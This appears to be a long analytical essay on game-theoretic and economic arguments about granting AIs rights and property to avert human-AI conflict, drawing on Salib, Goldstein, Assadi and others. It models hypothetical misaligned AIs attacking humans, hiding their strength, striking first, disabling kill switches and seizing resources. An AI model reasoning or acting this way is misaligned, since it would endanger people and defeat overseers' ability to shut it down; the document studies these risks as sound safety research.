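This supports the article's claim that reasons for peace can remain even after AIs become much more powerful. An AI with a 90% chance of winning could still do better by accepting a split than by fighting. But humans would then keep only between 8% and 28% of all resources, compared with at least 56% when the AI's chance was 30%. They would keep even less if the AI could win almost every time and destroy almost nothing.

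A peaceful decline of this kind could end in a takeover, since humans might give up control of their future without a war, so the risk formula should include it. In the case where rights cut the chance of conflict to 25%, peace lasts in the other 75%. If a tenth of those peaceful cases end in a loss of control, they add 7.5 percentage points to the risk. The total is then about 31%, slightly more than the 30% risk from refusing rights.

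Peace would save 20% of resources even in a world without AI rights, so that saving alone cannot show that rights are necessary. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights are needed because humans and AIs will not trust each other to keep to a peaceful division of resources unless courts enforce ordinary contracts between them.

Even if AIs have rights, they and humans might disagree about who would win a conflict. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while humans think it has only a 50% chance. The AI will insist on at least 72% of resources and humans on at least 40%, for a total of 112%, so no division can satisfy both. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

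In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a separate paper from the article with Salib, Goldstein argues that such failures are especially likely between humans and AIs because AIs' capabilities are hard to measure, their workings are hard to interpret, and they may analyse the same information differently from humans. This is a reason to doubt that rights would bring the chance of conflict close to zero.

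### The shifting-power problem

A bargain is harder to keep when one side is growing stronger, because that side can demand better terms later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how this shifting-power problem can lead states to fight wars that leave both sides worse off, even when both know each other's strength exactly.

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war against humans this year and will have a 60% chance next year, and that war would destroy 20% of all resources. If humans fight now, they can expect to end up with 56% of the original total. If they wait, the AI will be able to expect 48% from fighting, so it will accept no less, and humans can keep at most 52%, which is worse for them than attacking now.

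Both sides would prefer a bargain in which the AI promised to take only 35% next year. This is more than the 24% it could expect from war today, and humans would keep 65%. But by next year the AI could get 48% by fighting, so it would have a reason to break the promise. No court could enforce the promise against a victorious AI, so humans have no reason to believe it.

If the AI's chance of victory were going to rise only to 50%, humans could keep up to 60% by waiting, and peace would be possible. When both sides are very patient, Powell's condition for war is that 1 − *d* times the increase in the chance of victory exceeds *d*. With *d* at 20%, the chance must rise by more than 25 percentage points between one round of bargaining and the next.

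In this example, the humans start the war. When Salib and Goldstein explain how rights could raise the risk, they consider only an AI that grows strong and attacks. A rights regime could also lead humans who feared the AI's growth to attack, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its strength or attack first.

Powell shows that the advantage of surprise can cause war in much the same way. Suppose each side would win more than 62.5% of the time if it attacked by surprise, and war would again destroy 20% of all resources. Each side could then expect to get more than half of the original total by striking first, so no division would satisfy both. This supports Salib and Goldstein's fear of conflict when AIs have no rights, but giving AIs rights would not remove the advantage of surprise.

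#### When the bargain itself shifts power

In the examples above, the AI grows stronger regardless of what the two sides agree to. But paying an AI could also make it stronger. Computing power, which Salib and Goldstein often use as an example of what humans could offer, is useful both for an AI's ordinary goals and for winning a conflict.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem as two states dividing territory over many rounds. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. Gaining territory in one round improves a state's chance of winning a war in the next. It might seem that the weaker state has to fight at once, because each concession leads to another.

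The states never fight if the chance of victory changes smoothly with territory. Each time, the proposing state demands the most that the other would rather give up than fight over. Fearon calls these demands "salami tactics" because the state takes territory in thin slices.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of victory equals its share of the territory. Each slice is then *c*(1 − δ)², where *c* is the loss that war would inflict on the state that gives way, and δ is the value of the next round relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 and the loss from war equals the value of controlling all the territory for two rounds, each slice is 2 × 0.1², or 2% of the territory. A state that starts with half the territory loses everything after 25 rounds without a war, because no single demand is large enough to be worth fighting over.

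Concessions do not always lead to one side's elimination. Fearon finds that the outcome depends on how much a small gain in territory improves a state's chance of victory when the sides are roughly equal. If the gain helps only a little, concessions tend to lead towards a stable and roughly equal division. If it helps a lot, the side that starts ahead usually eliminates the other or comes close to it.

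The danger of letting AIs own wealth depends on how much an extra share of resources would raise their chance of winning a conflict with humans. If humans could defend themselves well with much less than half of all resources, AIs could grow rich without being able to force humans to accept their terms. But even modest payments to AIs could be dangerous if a small lead in computing power were enough to win.

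In Fearon's model, war becomes possible when a small concession, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, would cause a sudden jump in the receiving state's strength. The state asked to concede may fight instead, because the other cannot credibly promise not to use its new advantage. Conceding a data centre large enough to train a much stronger AI could have the same effect.

Trade with AIs differs from the territory in Fearon's model because trade can make both sides richer, whereas one state can gain land only if the other loses it. Humans could therefore grow wealthier in a rights regime while their chance of winning a conflict stayed the same or rose. The shifting-power problem arises only if AIs gain strength faster than humans do.

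AI wealth alone would probably grow gradually, but it could pay for research that led to a sudden breakthrough. Goldstein lists rapid, discontinuous increases in capability among the reasons humans and AIs may fail to make credible bargains. His proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their improvement. A cap would limit the shift in power itself.

Most of these models also treat humans as one player. Powell considers an exception, in which a governing faction chooses a war that its country as a whole would not want, because victory would help the faction stay in power. With AIs, the opposite mistake may be more likely. Companies that profit from trade with a growing AI could oppose action against it long after the wider public has reason to act.

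### What if wealth makes an attack more rewarding?

Salib and Goldstein's appendix uses a three-round game to model how trade keeps the peace. In each round, humans and AIs can honour a contract, break it, or end the game by attacking. Each side gains 4 in every round in which both honour the contract. A side that attacks alone finishes with 10 and leaves the other with 0, and if both attack in the same round, each finishes with 2. Three rounds of honest trade bring each side 12, more than the 10 from attacking alone, so both can do best by trading to the end.

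But an AI gets 10 from attacking, whether it attacks in the first round or the last. By the third round, it has earned 8 from trade, and these earnings don't increase what it can gain by attacking.

Suppose instead that each unit an AI has earned adds *k* to its payoff from attacking. In the third round, attacking brings the AI 10 + 8*k* and trading brings it 12, so it does better by attacking once *k* exceeds 0.25. Humans can foresee this and will attack in the third round too, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. With an attack certain in the third round, neither side has any reason to trade in the second. The same reasoning applies to the first round, so both sides attack at the start and get 2 each.

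More rounds can make peace easier to keep. Over *n* rounds, trade brings 4*n*, while an attack in the last round brings 10 + 4*k*(*n* − 1). Peace can hold for ten rounds if *k* is below 0.83, and for a hundred if it is below about 0.98. If the AI kept all its earnings when it attacked, *k* would be 1 and no number of rounds would be enough.

A game with no fixed last round would solve the problem of an AI that just keeps its earnings. At any point, the AI only has to compare the gain from attacking with the value of future trade. If each round counts for 1% less than the one before, endless trade worth 4 a round is worth 400, far more than the 10 gained by attacking.

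Removing the last round is not enough to keep the peace if wealth increases the gain from an attack. Suppose an attack brings 10 plus half of the AI's wealth, in addition to the wealth itself. Attacking then becomes better than trading once the AI has earned 780, which takes 195 rounds. If both sides can foresee that moment, it has the same effect as a fixed last round, because each has a reason to attack before the other does. Uncertainty about when it will come might keep the peace for longer.

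Peace could last indefinitely if trade also became more valuable as the AI grew richer. An AI with twice as much computing power might gain twice as much from each contract with humans, but only if humans still had something worth buying.

### Can humans keep a conflict costly?

Salib and Goldstein reply that the risk depends on how strong AIs are relative to humans. If humans become better at inflicting losses on AIs as fast as AIs grow stronger, attacking humans can remain a bad choice for AIs. Legal duties could slow the growth in AIs' strength, and investment in defence could help humans improve faster. In the long run, Salib and Goldstein hope for a balance like the one between superpowers, in which a serious conflict would harm both sides too much for either to consider it.

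One possible defence is a global "kill switch", a set of procedures for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI. Critics doubt that anyone could build a reliable one. Salib and Goldstein answer that an unreliable one would still help, because an AI that might be shut down in the middle of an attack has more reason to avoid a conflict. Suppose an AI had a 90% chance of victory, and a switch that worked half the time reduced it to 45%. If war destroyed 20% of resources, humans could then keep between 44% and 64% of all resources in a peaceful split, instead of between 8% and 28%.

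Humans could also threaten to destroy things that AIs value more than humans do. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an attack. Most everyday computing uses other hardware, so humans would lose less than the AIs. If an AI had a 90% chance of winning but expected to inherit only half of what it valued, war would be worth 45% to it instead of 72%. Humans could then keep up to 55% in a peaceful split.

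When war would be more destructive, power can also shift further without causing it. If war would destroy 40% of resources instead of 20%, the sudden increase in power needed to cause war under Powell's condition rises from 25 percentage points to about 67.

These defences have drawbacks. Humans could use a kill switch to start a conflict as well as to survive one, so an AI might see it as a reason to strike first. A system that responded only to an attack would be less threatening, but an AI might disable it in advance or stockpile enough chips that it didn't need new ones. A wealthy AI could spend more on these countermeasures than a poor one.

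Humans would also have to maintain their defences for as long as the danger lasted, and the expense could itself become a reason for war. Powell shows that if preserving the peace costs more than fighting would destroy, at least one side prefers to fight. If fighting would destroy 20% of all resources, this would happen once humans and AIs together spent more than 20% on their forces. In a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

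Deterring AIs might cost much less than that, especially if protecting chip factories and data centres took only a few systems. But governments would have to start spending before the danger was obvious, and taxpayers who had never traded with an AI would probably pay much of the bill.

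## Would owning property give an AI a reason to keep the peace?

Like defences, wealth could make an attack less attractive to an AI if attacking would mean losing something it wanted to keep. Salib and Goldstein think this would be human labour, which could remain worth buying because of comparative advantage. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property would be afraid to undermine the rules that protect it, even if they had no use for human labour.

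Economic ties seem to discourage violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, neither side could have replaced the other's labour with machines.

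### Comparative advantage

People could sell AIs land, minerals and machines, but only until AIs own everything they want. After that, people have only their labour to offer. For a while they may do some jobs, such as delicate manual work, more cheaply than AIs. Salib and Goldstein expect that advantage to run out eventually.

Comparative advantage could last longer, because it depends on what a worker gives up by doing a job. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of billing. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Betty is slower.

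An AI might make the same calculation about its computer chips. Suppose a misaligned AI wants only to discover prime numbers, and values an hour's work by one of its chips at $1,000. Its servers need a repair. The AI could steer a robot to do it, which would take up one chip for an hour. A human technician who charges $30 an hour would need ten hours. Hiring the technician costs $300 and frees $1,000 worth of computing, so the AI gains $700. It would pay up to $100 an hour for the work.

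Salib and Goldstein think such trade could make people very rich. If an hour on the chip were worth $10,000 to the AI, it would pay up to $1,000 an hour for the same repair. It could also pay with things it produces cheaply, such as vaccine formulas.

### When would an AI stop hiring humans?

Wages could also fall. If the AI's robots improved until the repair took a tenth of a chip-hour, the AI would pay the technician at most $100 for it, or $10 an hour. The technician would still have a comparative advantage, but could not live on the wage. Wages would hold up only if the value of a chip-hour rose as fast as robots got better at human jobs.

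People hire help because their own time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to run short of chips or energy instead. People need energy to live, but they don't need AI chips. Suppose a robot uses 2 units of energy to do a repair, while a human technician uses 20 in food, heating and transport. An AI short of energy would then waste it by hiring the technician. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

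An AI could move from one situation to the other. If it solved a chip shortage by building more chips, it would need more electricity to run them.

Comparative advantage shows only that the AI gains more by hiring people than by leaving them alone. It might gain even more by taking what they own. A technician who makes 200 repairs a year saves the AI $140,000. If the land and electricity that support the technician were worth $200,000 a year to the AI, the AI would gain more by taking them, unless the cost and risk of doing so exceeded $60,000 a year.

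At most, comparative advantage protects the lives of people whose work an AI wants. It does little for children, the very old and the seriously ill, who have little or no labour to sell. It also does not protect anyone's freedom, since an enslaved technician could still make repairs.

An AI with no use for human labour might still spare people because it cared about them. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, asks why an AI that could delete its own moral sense would keep it. She compares the AI to people offered a pill that would stop them caring about babies, who would refuse to take it even for a reward. But this reasoning applies only if the AI already cares about people, and a misaligned AI might not.

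### Fear of being next

Assadi's argument is meant for a world in which human labour has lost its value, AIs do all the work, and people live on income from the land, shares and other assets they own. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska, whose property he values at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Concern for Alaskans is part of the answer, but he thinks the main reason is that a seizure would make every other owner wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing.

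Guive Assadi's chief historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and industry after the Russian Revolution. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, as his essay acknowledges, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the seizures. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were producing things. Taking property from people who no longer worked would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs that were doing the work.

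A simple calculation shows how frightened they would have to be. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose the seizure also creates a chance *q* that the AI will later lose everything in the same way. Its expected wealth becomes

(1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*)

times what it was before, which is a loss whenever *q* is greater than *h*. If humans owned half of all wealth, an AI would need to see more than a 50% chance of being next. If they owned 1%, anything above a 1% chance would be enough. The damage from fighting and the loss of output would strengthen the deterrent further.

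The less humans own, the safer their property could be, provided that AIs still regard robbing them as a dangerous precedent. But if humans are a small, idle group, AIs might treat them as a special case.

The argument does not require an AI to care about people. Assadi applies it to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It would prefer to own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but a revolt might fail, so it would compare how many paperclips it could expect from working and from revolting. Assadi makes an exception for AIs that want to hurt people for its own sake, since bargaining with them is probably impossible.

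### What would break the argument?

AIs would have less to fear if they could replace the present property system with one that protected them and left humans out. Assadi considers three such systems: property for one dominant AI, property for AIs that coordinate far better than humans, and property for AIs only.

#### One dominant AI

An AI that could do everything for itself would not need anyone else to work, to invest or to trust it. Assadi thinks the most likely route to this is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software so quickly that one system far surpasses the rest of the world. He puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%.

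He starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. It depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. When AIs do the research, better software lets them do more of it with the same computers, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling of total research takes less time than the one before. With *r* at 1.5, each takes about 71% as long. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would in theory take about three and a half years. With *r* at 0.7, each would take 23% longer than the last, and progress would slow down.

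The evidence on *r* is poor. Assadi reports that estimates for crop research are typically below 1, while those for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. He thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in AI research recently. His estimate for an explosion is much lower because recent AI research also had a growing supply of chips and of data from people. An explosion would leave no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to generate all their own data.

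Assadi accepts in the interview that property rights would do little to restrain a single AI that no longer needed the rest of the economy. If the true chance of an intelligence explosion producing such an AI were 50%, his proposal could fail about half the time for this reason alone.

Without an explosion, he expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because they are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. They would work alongside people for years and build up property under human law. His examples of what AIs cannot do date from January 2026, and some of those gaps may close quickly, but his argument only requires that they not all close at once.

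#### AIs that coordinate far better than humans

If AIs could always coordinate, they could rob humans without fearing each other. Assadi doubts this, because hidden information and broken promises could divide AIs from each other as well as from humans. One proposed solution is a treaty bot, an AI that the parties build together to enforce their agreement. But one party could secretly build in a weakness to exploit later, and a less capable party might not be able to inspect the bot properly.

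#### Property for AIs only

AIs might agree that only AIs have property rights. Assadi replies that there are many natural ways to divide the world into camps, and most never lead to war. He sees no reason to expect a split between humans and AIs rather than alliances that mix the two. He also thinks refusing AIs property would make a split between humans and AIs more likely by giving AIs a shared grievance, and he points to slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately.

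### Would AIs see humans as a precedent?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, doubts that AIs would see themselves in the humans' position. They could respect the property only of owners who do useful work. Assadi answers that newer AIs will make today's AIs obsolete too, so an AI that expects to live on its savings one day needs a rule that protects idle owners.

Filan then imagines AIs that never become obsolete because they are the most capable AIs possible. They make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40%, and humans do no work. Assadi suggests that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages, which could cost the strongest AIs more than they gained. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replies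 that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, and that the economy may always need small, cheap models for simple work. They leave open how easily AIs could make such threats. In this case, human property would be safe only while the strongest AIs still needed other AIs' labour.

People already kill animals and take their land. Assadi, following the researcher Katja Grace, says people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan suggests that advanced AIs might also cooperate in ways humans could not understand. Assadi replies that a man who sells ice cream on a beach may never understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon does not seize his stall, because both started out under the same property law.

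Filan's example of pigs is harder to answer. Humans kill pigs without worrying that they are setting an example for AIs that may one day be stronger than humans. Assadi says that animals do not respect each other's lives. He also says that most people have never thought about AIs as possible successors, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan believes that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, although they have certainly thought about AIs as successors.

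Filan also worries about a chain reaction. Even if seizing human property were a mistake for every AI, each might have a 0.5% chance of doing it anyway, and once one had, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would seize property is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 500 AIs, it is about 92%. Assadi calls this possibility "somewhat concerning" and suggests that AIs might police one another.

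Assadi considers the colonisation of Tasmania the closest historical parallel to an AI takeover that he knows of. By his account, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. The Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no government to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and removed the rest to a penal colony, where they died out, though some people of mixed descent remain.

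Assadi gives two reasons to expect humans to fare better: the gap in ability would start out much smaller, and humans and AIs would begin under the same property law. Filan replies that the gap would presumably grow just as large eventually. Assadi thinks that by then humans and AIs would have shared a property system for a very long time. But his own account of American history suggests that legal ties may not be enough. The Cherokees lost their land even though they had treaties with the federal government and had adopted a similar system of government.

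### Would a stronger AI trade or steal?

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) models an AI that cares nothing for humans and wants zinc that they own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. It buys if it expects humans to punish theft, and they will punish it only if that costs them less than the theft. If the theft costs them 100 and punishing it costs 60, the threat of punishment is credible, so the AI buys. If punishing it costs 150, they will let the AI keep the zinc, so the AI steals.

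Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If it takes everything, humans may flee to the territory of a rival AI, or stop producing more than they need. It may therefore prefer to take less and leave them a reason to stay and work. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. If it values the next period at δ times the present one, it takes the moderate share when

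δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, δ must be at least two-thirds.

If the AI has only one chance to take from humans, they can refuse to produce a surplus until it pays them in advance. A patient AI will pay if trading with humans is worth more to it than leaving them alone.

| Situation | Patient AI | Impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can credibly punish theft | Trades | Trades |
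| AI is too strong to punish, but humans can flee to a rival | Takes a moderate share | Takes everything, and humans flee |
| AI is too strong to punish, and humans are trapped | Taxes them | Takes everything, repeatedly |
| AI is too strong to punish and has one chance to take | Pays in advance | Ignores them |

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs short-term goals to make them safe could therefore make a powerful one more destructive. However, his model leaves out that patience also makes an AI more willing to wait until it can win a conflict with few losses.

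The model also assumes that the AI needs human producers. If it could seize the mines and run them with robots, still getting 40 or more in every later period, then *s* would be at least as large as *T*, and taxation would not be better than theft however patient the AI was. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage to explain why the AI would value human output, so his argument fails wherever comparative advantage doesn't give the AI a reason to value it.

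In most of these cases, the model implies that an AI would protect productive humans and their output, but not their property. An AI that taxes humans leaves them only enough to keep them working. Thompson accepts that it might also enslave them, but argues that a patient AI would avoid treatment that reduced their output.

### Partial expropriation

An AI could also take some of what humans own without destroying the property system. Assadi argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. But he says the Spanish allowed this because it made Mexico easier to govern. Those rulers kept their position because they were useful, and humans who did no work might not be useful to an AI.

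Assadi regards Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans as economically rational, though not necessarily just. Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which Assadi estimates would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land. The United States would have acquired most of the rest through what Assadi calls semi-coerced sales. Andrew Jackson later abandoned this policy and removed the Cherokees from their land. Assadi thinks this was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States.

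Filan then asks whether a war that wiped out, say, 10% of human property is likely. Assadi thinks such a war is much more likely if AIs have no property rights. If they have them, he expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property by working and investing, and sees no reason for humans to fight them over it. But he concedes that wars and revolutions will continue, and that some people will lose their property.

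AIs with enough political influence might be able to take human wealth without a war, by supporting a heavy tax on land and shares that exempted AI owners. Suppose humans held 20% of all wealth and the tax transferred half of that to AIs. Each AI's wealth would grow by 12.5%, so it would object only if it saw more than an 11% chance of losing everything as a result. A lawful tax that applied only to humans might seem much less risky than that to AIs. Assadi's argument is therefore a better reason to expect AIs to preserve the property system than to expect them to leave human property alone.

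An AI's ownership of property protects human lives only indirectly. Assadi points out that most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies, so an AI would gain little by killing them for materials. Filan replies that people need some of that other matter to live. People could lose most of their share of a much richer world and still live well, but only if what remained could buy enough food and energy.

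Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He estimates the chance of a software intelligence explosion separately, although he names the sudden rise of one dominant AI as a major source of the extinction or enslavement risk. His risk estimate excludes futures in which people survive and remain free but lose most of their property.

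## Who gains from the arrangement, and who loses if it fails?

Assadi's risk estimates cover humanity as a whole, but a few companies and their customers could collect most of the early gains from AI wealth. The table shows what each group could gain if AIs own wealth and remain peaceful, and what it would lose in a takeover.

| Party | Gains if the arrangement works | Loses if it ends in a takeover |
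|---|---|---|
| Developers | In a rights regime, perhaps a share of AIs' earnings; in a deal, the AI's cooperation | Their business, and the same control over their lives that everyone else loses |
| AIs | Money and property to spend on their own goals | The AI that takes over loses nothing; rival AIs could lose everything they own |
| Trading partners | Wages, profits and AI services | As much as the wider public, plus their trade with AIs |
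| Wider public | Cheaper goods, medical advances and perhaps tax revenue, though some people lose their jobs | Control over their future, and possibly their lives |
| Future people | A richer and perhaps safer world | Control over their lives, or the chance to exist at all |

The groups overlap, since a developer's engineers are also members of the public, as are pension savers who own some of its shares. But only an AI that expects to win could gain if the arrangement fails.

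Some people would lose even if the arrangement worked. Salib and Goldstein compare the changes AI could bring with the rapid outsourcing of American jobs to China in the early 2000s, which left many workers behind. They warn that AI progress could wipe out people's advantages at particular jobs within years instead of decades.

### The developer's decision

A developer may accept far more risk than is good for everyone together, because most of the harm from a takeover is an externality. Suppose a developer can let a misaligned AI work and keep part of what it earns. Compared with leaving the AI switched off, the developer gains 10, the AI gains 5 and customers gain 20. There is also some chance of a catastrophe, which would cost the developer 100 and everyone else 100,000. For simplicity, the gains arrive whether or not the catastrophe happens.

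If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the developer expects to lose 100*p*, so it does better by going ahead whenever *p* is below 10%. For everyone together, the gains total 35 and the losses from a catastrophe total 100,100, so going ahead is worthwhile only if *p* is below 35/100,100, or about 0.035%. If a misaligned AI's gain should not count, the limit falls to 0.03%.

If the chance of failure is 1%, for example, the developer gains 10 and expects to lose 1, while everyone together gains 35 and expects to lose 1,001. The developer can estimate the danger correctly and still go ahead, because it receives 29% of the gains and bears only 0.1% of the loss. Threatening to sue it afterwards would change little, since no company could pay for a loss this large.

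Customers have a similar problem. If everyone in the world were a customer and shared the gain of 20 equally, customers as a group would want to accept the arrangement only if the risk were below 0.02%. But each customer decides alone, and one purchase adds very little risk, nearly all of which falls on other people. So customers might keep buying from an AI that they would vote to switch off.

Externalities can be benefits too. Suppose that paying an AI to reveal its misalignment would cost the developer 1 and cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a reduction worth 100 to everyone else but only 0.1 to the developer. A developer that considered only its own interests would not pay. Such developers would therefore offer too few deals of this kind, as well as taking too many risks for profit.

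### Who keeps what an AI earns?

Under present law, an AI's owner keeps everything the AI earns. The complaint that developers take the gains therefore applies more to present law than to a system of AI rights, in which an AI could turn down its developer's work, sell its labour to a competitor and keep the pay. Assadi told Filan that he would let AIs refuse tasks and own anything a person can own, including land, shares and bonds. He would give these rights only to AIs with persistent desires and fairly consistent goals, and not to models like Claude 4.5 Opus.

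In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Salib agreed that his proposal was radical from developers' point of view. They could no longer keep an AI on their own computers, run it only when they wished and choose all of its work.

Filan compared the proposal with demands that companies publish the weights of every model they train. He thinks such demands effectively call for a pause in AI development, because companies will not spend heavily on a model they cannot profit from. He added that listeners who are afraid of AI might see this as a great advantage.

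Salib agreed that companies might stop building such AIs if Congress simply gave rights to every system above a certain capability level. They might build systems less able to pursue their own goals, or move to a country where they could still own their AIs. The public at home would fare worst if companies moved abroad, because it would lose the jobs and taxes but remain exposed to a takeover.

In another version, each AI would owe its creator a share of its revenue, perhaps 15% or 20%, until investors had received a large multiple of what they put in. Salib mentioned a hundredfold return and compared the idea to OpenAI's limit on investors' profits, which he thought had not put anyone off investing. He suggested that an AI might accept these terms because it would rather exist and repay its creator than never exist.

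A limit of a hundred times the training cost would constrain developers very little at first. Suppose an AI costs $1 billion to train, and its revenue is $2 billion in the first year and grows by 30% a year. A developer with a 15% share would receive $300 million in the first year and recover the training cost during the third. The total it receives would not reach the limit until the eighteenth year.

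Requiring an AI to pay its developer a share of revenue could also prevent some useful trades. Suppose a service costs the AI 90 to provide and a customer will pay at most 100. Both could gain from the sale, but if the AI owes its developer 15% of the price, it would lose money even at 100, so it will not sell. Filan pointed out that a cap would at least end this problem eventually. Salib accepted that fewer trades would make peace slightly less valuable, which could lead to conflict if peace was only just worth keeping.

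The table applies these arrangements to the earlier example. Under each arrangement, the AI's work brings customers 20 and leaves 15 for the developer and the AI to divide. The last column leaves out the AI's own gain.

| Arrangement | Developer's gain | AI's gain | Chance of catastrophe the developer would accept | Chance justified by human gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the AI and keeps everything | 15 | 0 | 15% | 0.035% |
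| Developer pays the AI a third | 10 | 5 | 10% | 0.030% |
| AI has rights but owes the developer a fifth | 3 | 12 | 3% | 0.023% |
| AI has rights and owes nothing | 0 | 15 | 0% | 0.020% |

Giving AIs rights makes the developer more cautious here, because it gains less from running the AI. But its gain would have to fall to 0.035 before it was as cautious as someone who counted everybody's interests, and nobody would build an AI for so little. Any share large enough to keep developers in business therefore leaves them willing to take too much risk. Such a share also gives them a reason to oppose limits on AI wealth, since they would earn more as their AIs grew richer.

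### Would developers make AIs that want to repay them?

Assadi argues that rights would give developers a stronger commercial reason to solve misalignment. An AI that can demand wages may refuse to give its creator anything. To recover their training costs, companies would then have to create AIs that wanted to pay them back, and he thinks only aligned AIs would.

Suppose an aligned AI could earn 100 a year. If its developer owns it, a misaligned version that works badly might still bring in 70, so alignment is worth 30 to the developer. If the AI has rights, it might pay the developer 60 if aligned and nothing if misaligned, so alignment would be worth 60, twice as much.

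However, a company in this position wants an AI that pays its creator, and such an AI may not be safe for the public. Training could make an AI hand over its wages without changing its other goals. An AI with a long-term plan might also pay willingly, because paying would lead people to trust it. And if developers made AIs that handed over most of their income, the gains would go back to the developers.

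Assadi's proposal is also hard to combine with Salib's revenue share. If the law requires every AI to pay its developer 15%, even a misaligned AI has to pay, so the developer has less reason to make the AI want to pay. Without such a law, developers have a stronger reason to work on alignment, but they may not be able to raise the money to train the AI.

### Who benefits from a voluntary deal?

In a deal, the developer decides what to offer, when, and what to ask for in return. It also keeps whatever the AI provides, such as a confession of misalignment, help with safety research or better work on the company's products. The claim that developers take the benefits is therefore more accurate for deals than for a rights regime.

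How much the public gains depends on what the developer does with the AI's cooperation. If an AI reveals that it is misaligned and the developer warns other companies, people everywhere are safer. If the developer tells no one and keeps selling access to the model, it gains a more manageable product but the public gains little. The same payment could lead to either outcome, so the public has an interest in what a deal requires the developer to disclose.

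### The case that everyone would be richer

Salib and Goldstein believe that AI rights would enrich people well beyond the AI companies. They make the economic case in *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a longer article, published by the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the gains from AI. They compare company-owned AIs to serfs and slaves, whose work often made their owners rich but left everyone else poorer.

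They give four reasons to expect this from unfree AI labour as well.

- An AI that cannot keep what it earns has little reason to work hard.
- It also has little reason to invent anything, since its owner would take the invention.
- Its owner may keep it from the most valuable work. OpenAI, for example, would probably not let its best models do research for Anthropic.
- Courts cannot hold it to a contract or make it pay for damage, so the law has to influence it indirectly, through its owner.

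As historical evidence, Salib and Goldstein cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by between 39% and 86% and total output by nearly 18%. They also cite Kornai's finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany.

The comparison with serfdom has two weaknesses. First, developers can retrain an AI to want to work, which no landlord could do to a serf, although Salib and Goldstein argue that controlling AIs would be expensive and would not put them in the right jobs. Second, and more seriously, freed serfs were people, so their higher incomes were part of the gain to humanity, whereas whatever a free AI spends on its own goals is a loss to humans. If total output rose by 18%, humans would be better off only if AIs consumed less than about 15% of the new total.

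Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would take resources from humans, and rely on faster growth to make up for it. In their example, AIs with rights consume half of everything. Humans are then worse off until output reaches double what it would have been without AI rights.

How long that takes depends on the growth rates, which they do not give. If the economy would grow at 3% a year without rights and 5% with them, output with rights would be twice as high as without them after ln 2 / ln(1.05/1.03), or about 36 years. If rights raised growth only to 4%, it would take about 72 years. If rights raised growth to 5% but AIs consumed nine-tenths of output, humans would have to wait about 120 years.

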